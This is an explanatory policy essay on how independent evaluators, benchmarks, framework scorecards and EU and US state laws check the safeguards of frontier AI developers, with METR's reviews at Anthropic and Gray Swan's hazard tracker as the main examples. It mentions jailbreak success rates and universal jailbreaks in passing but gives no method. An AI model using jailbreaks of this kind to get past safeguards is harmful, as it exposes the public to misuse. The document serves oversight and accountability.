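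In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

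Those removals can be extensive. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

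On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. Outsiders can see that the reviewer and the developer disagree, but they lack much of the evidence needed to decide who is right. The cuts to the published evidence had been minor in 2025. As reviewers get deeper access, more of what persuades them may be impossible to publish, in which case the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer.

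That makes the reviewer's independence more important. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. A firm that invests so much in evaluating AI developers has a reason to stay on good terms with the few that might give it access. A levy on developers, paid out by a body they don't control, would weaken that incentive.

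### What each kind of check can support

Checks differ in how much access they need, and more access generally supports a stronger claim.

| Kind of check | Access needed | Claim it can support | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The company's reports, ideally uncut | The policy exists and the argument is coherent | Whether the documents describe the system accurately |
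| Testing the public product | An ordinary account | The safeguard did or did not stop these attacks on these dates | Which part of the system stopped them, and whether other versions have the same protection |
| Privileged testing | Models without safeguards, or the safeguards' internal scores | How much the safeguard adds, and how it fares against a well-informed attacker | Whether the safeguard stays on after the test |
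| Audit over a period | Logs, settings and staff | The safeguard ran as designed throughout the period | Whether it judged requests correctly |

None of these checks provides the comparison needed to show that the safeguard reduced harm. An auditor could inspect a company's comparison, but only after someone had made it.

Document review requires the fewest resources of any check, and its reviewers are the easiest to mislead. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not change the review's conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak inferences in it, but they are unlikely to discover a platform that the company forgot to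 list.

Government institutes do some of the best-known privileged testing. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks are strong evidence that safeguards can fail. But the institute did not name the models in its comparison of jailbreak times, so a buyer could not use that result to choose between products. This kind of test also cannot establish that a company runs the same safeguard on every platform. Institute staff could have attacked Anthropic's classifiers for a year without learning that the classifiers were off for contractors, unless someone had given them a contractor's account.

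*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to label audits by their depth. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review would sit towards the lower end, since it relied on good faith. Such labels would help a buyer who now sees only that a model has been "independently assessed". But buyers would also need the audit's findings, because the level describes only how thorough the audit was, and an auditor at the highest level might conclude with great confidence that a safeguard is poor.

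### Repeating the same test on every model

An outside evaluator can remove much of a developer's freedom to choose its tests by running the same tests on every developer's models. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan tests new models as they come out and publishes every result, so a developer cannot hold back a bad score. On the chemical weapons test, 1.4% of single attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A developer could not have shown how its model compared with its rivals' by publishing only its own figure.

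Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot inflate their scores by training on them, deliberately or by accident. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are realistic or the grading is right. Gray Swan could let an auditor inspect the questions, as Anthropic let one inspect its unedited report.

The tracker's chemical and biological scores don't measure how quickly a company closes an attacker's account or fixes a jailbreak. A developer can also change its filters without releasing a new model, so readers need to check when each chart's scores were measured. Gray Swan works in AI security, where model developers are potential customers, and this is presumably one reason it publishes an independence policy. The tracker is too new to show a trend, but if Gray Swan keeps the tests stable for a few years, the tracker could supply some of the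 common measurements over time that Bengio and colleagues found scarce.

### What companies have promised in writing

Outsiders can also compare what developers have committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). In the latest version, Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The table shows the median score in each area and the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice on every criterion.

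| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

A typical company could therefore nearly triple its score by copying commitments that its competitors have already made, which undermines the excuse that better commitments are impractical. Copying would help least with analysing risks and setting limits, where even the best practices combined score only 28%, so nobody seems to have solved this problem.

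None of the 12 companies proved that its safeguards against misuse were sufficient to meet its own standard, and none scored above 25% on that criterion. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, described any outside check on whether these safeguards were sufficient, and both left it optional. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

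These grades assess documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. A promise to hire an outside auditor earns credit even if the auditor is incompetent. The grading also required judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped G42 write the framework that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

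Low scores show that the frameworks, though not necessarily the safeguards, are a poor basis for holding companies to account. This is a problem because lawmakers have begun to rely on the frameworks.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test the models against attacks and document the results. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, by fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

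A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model explaining why they consider its remaining risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they have searched and found nobody qualified.

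European rules therefore require a control, disclosure about it and some evidence that it works. But the code does not define "sufficiently robust", so the developer proposes a standard and the AI Office decides whether to accept it. Most of the evidence goes to the regulator rather than the public. That may be appropriate for details that would help attackers, provided the regulator has enough expert staff to challenge the evidence.

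California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". A developer could apparently meet that requirement by describing a very limited use of third parties. The law makes a company's promises binding but sets no minimum for how well a safeguard has to work, so a company with a vague framework has less to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

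SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban may do more to keep claims of effectiveness honest than the publishing rules do, because a company that advertises a safeguard as proven would want to be able to show reasonable grounds for the claim.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the law's definition concerns events in which people were hurt or a catastrophic risk materialized. A filter that was off for months without any known injury would probably not count, although an assessor would want to know about it. If developers also had to report serious safeguard lapses, even those that caused no harm, regulators would have much better evidence of whether safeguards keep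 running.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have put pressure on developers to show that their safeguards worked. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, so it mostly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

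Companies have also made promises that the law doesn't require. Anthropic reports signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with a two-week review of its documents or a year-long audit of its logs, but these would support very different claims about its safeguards.
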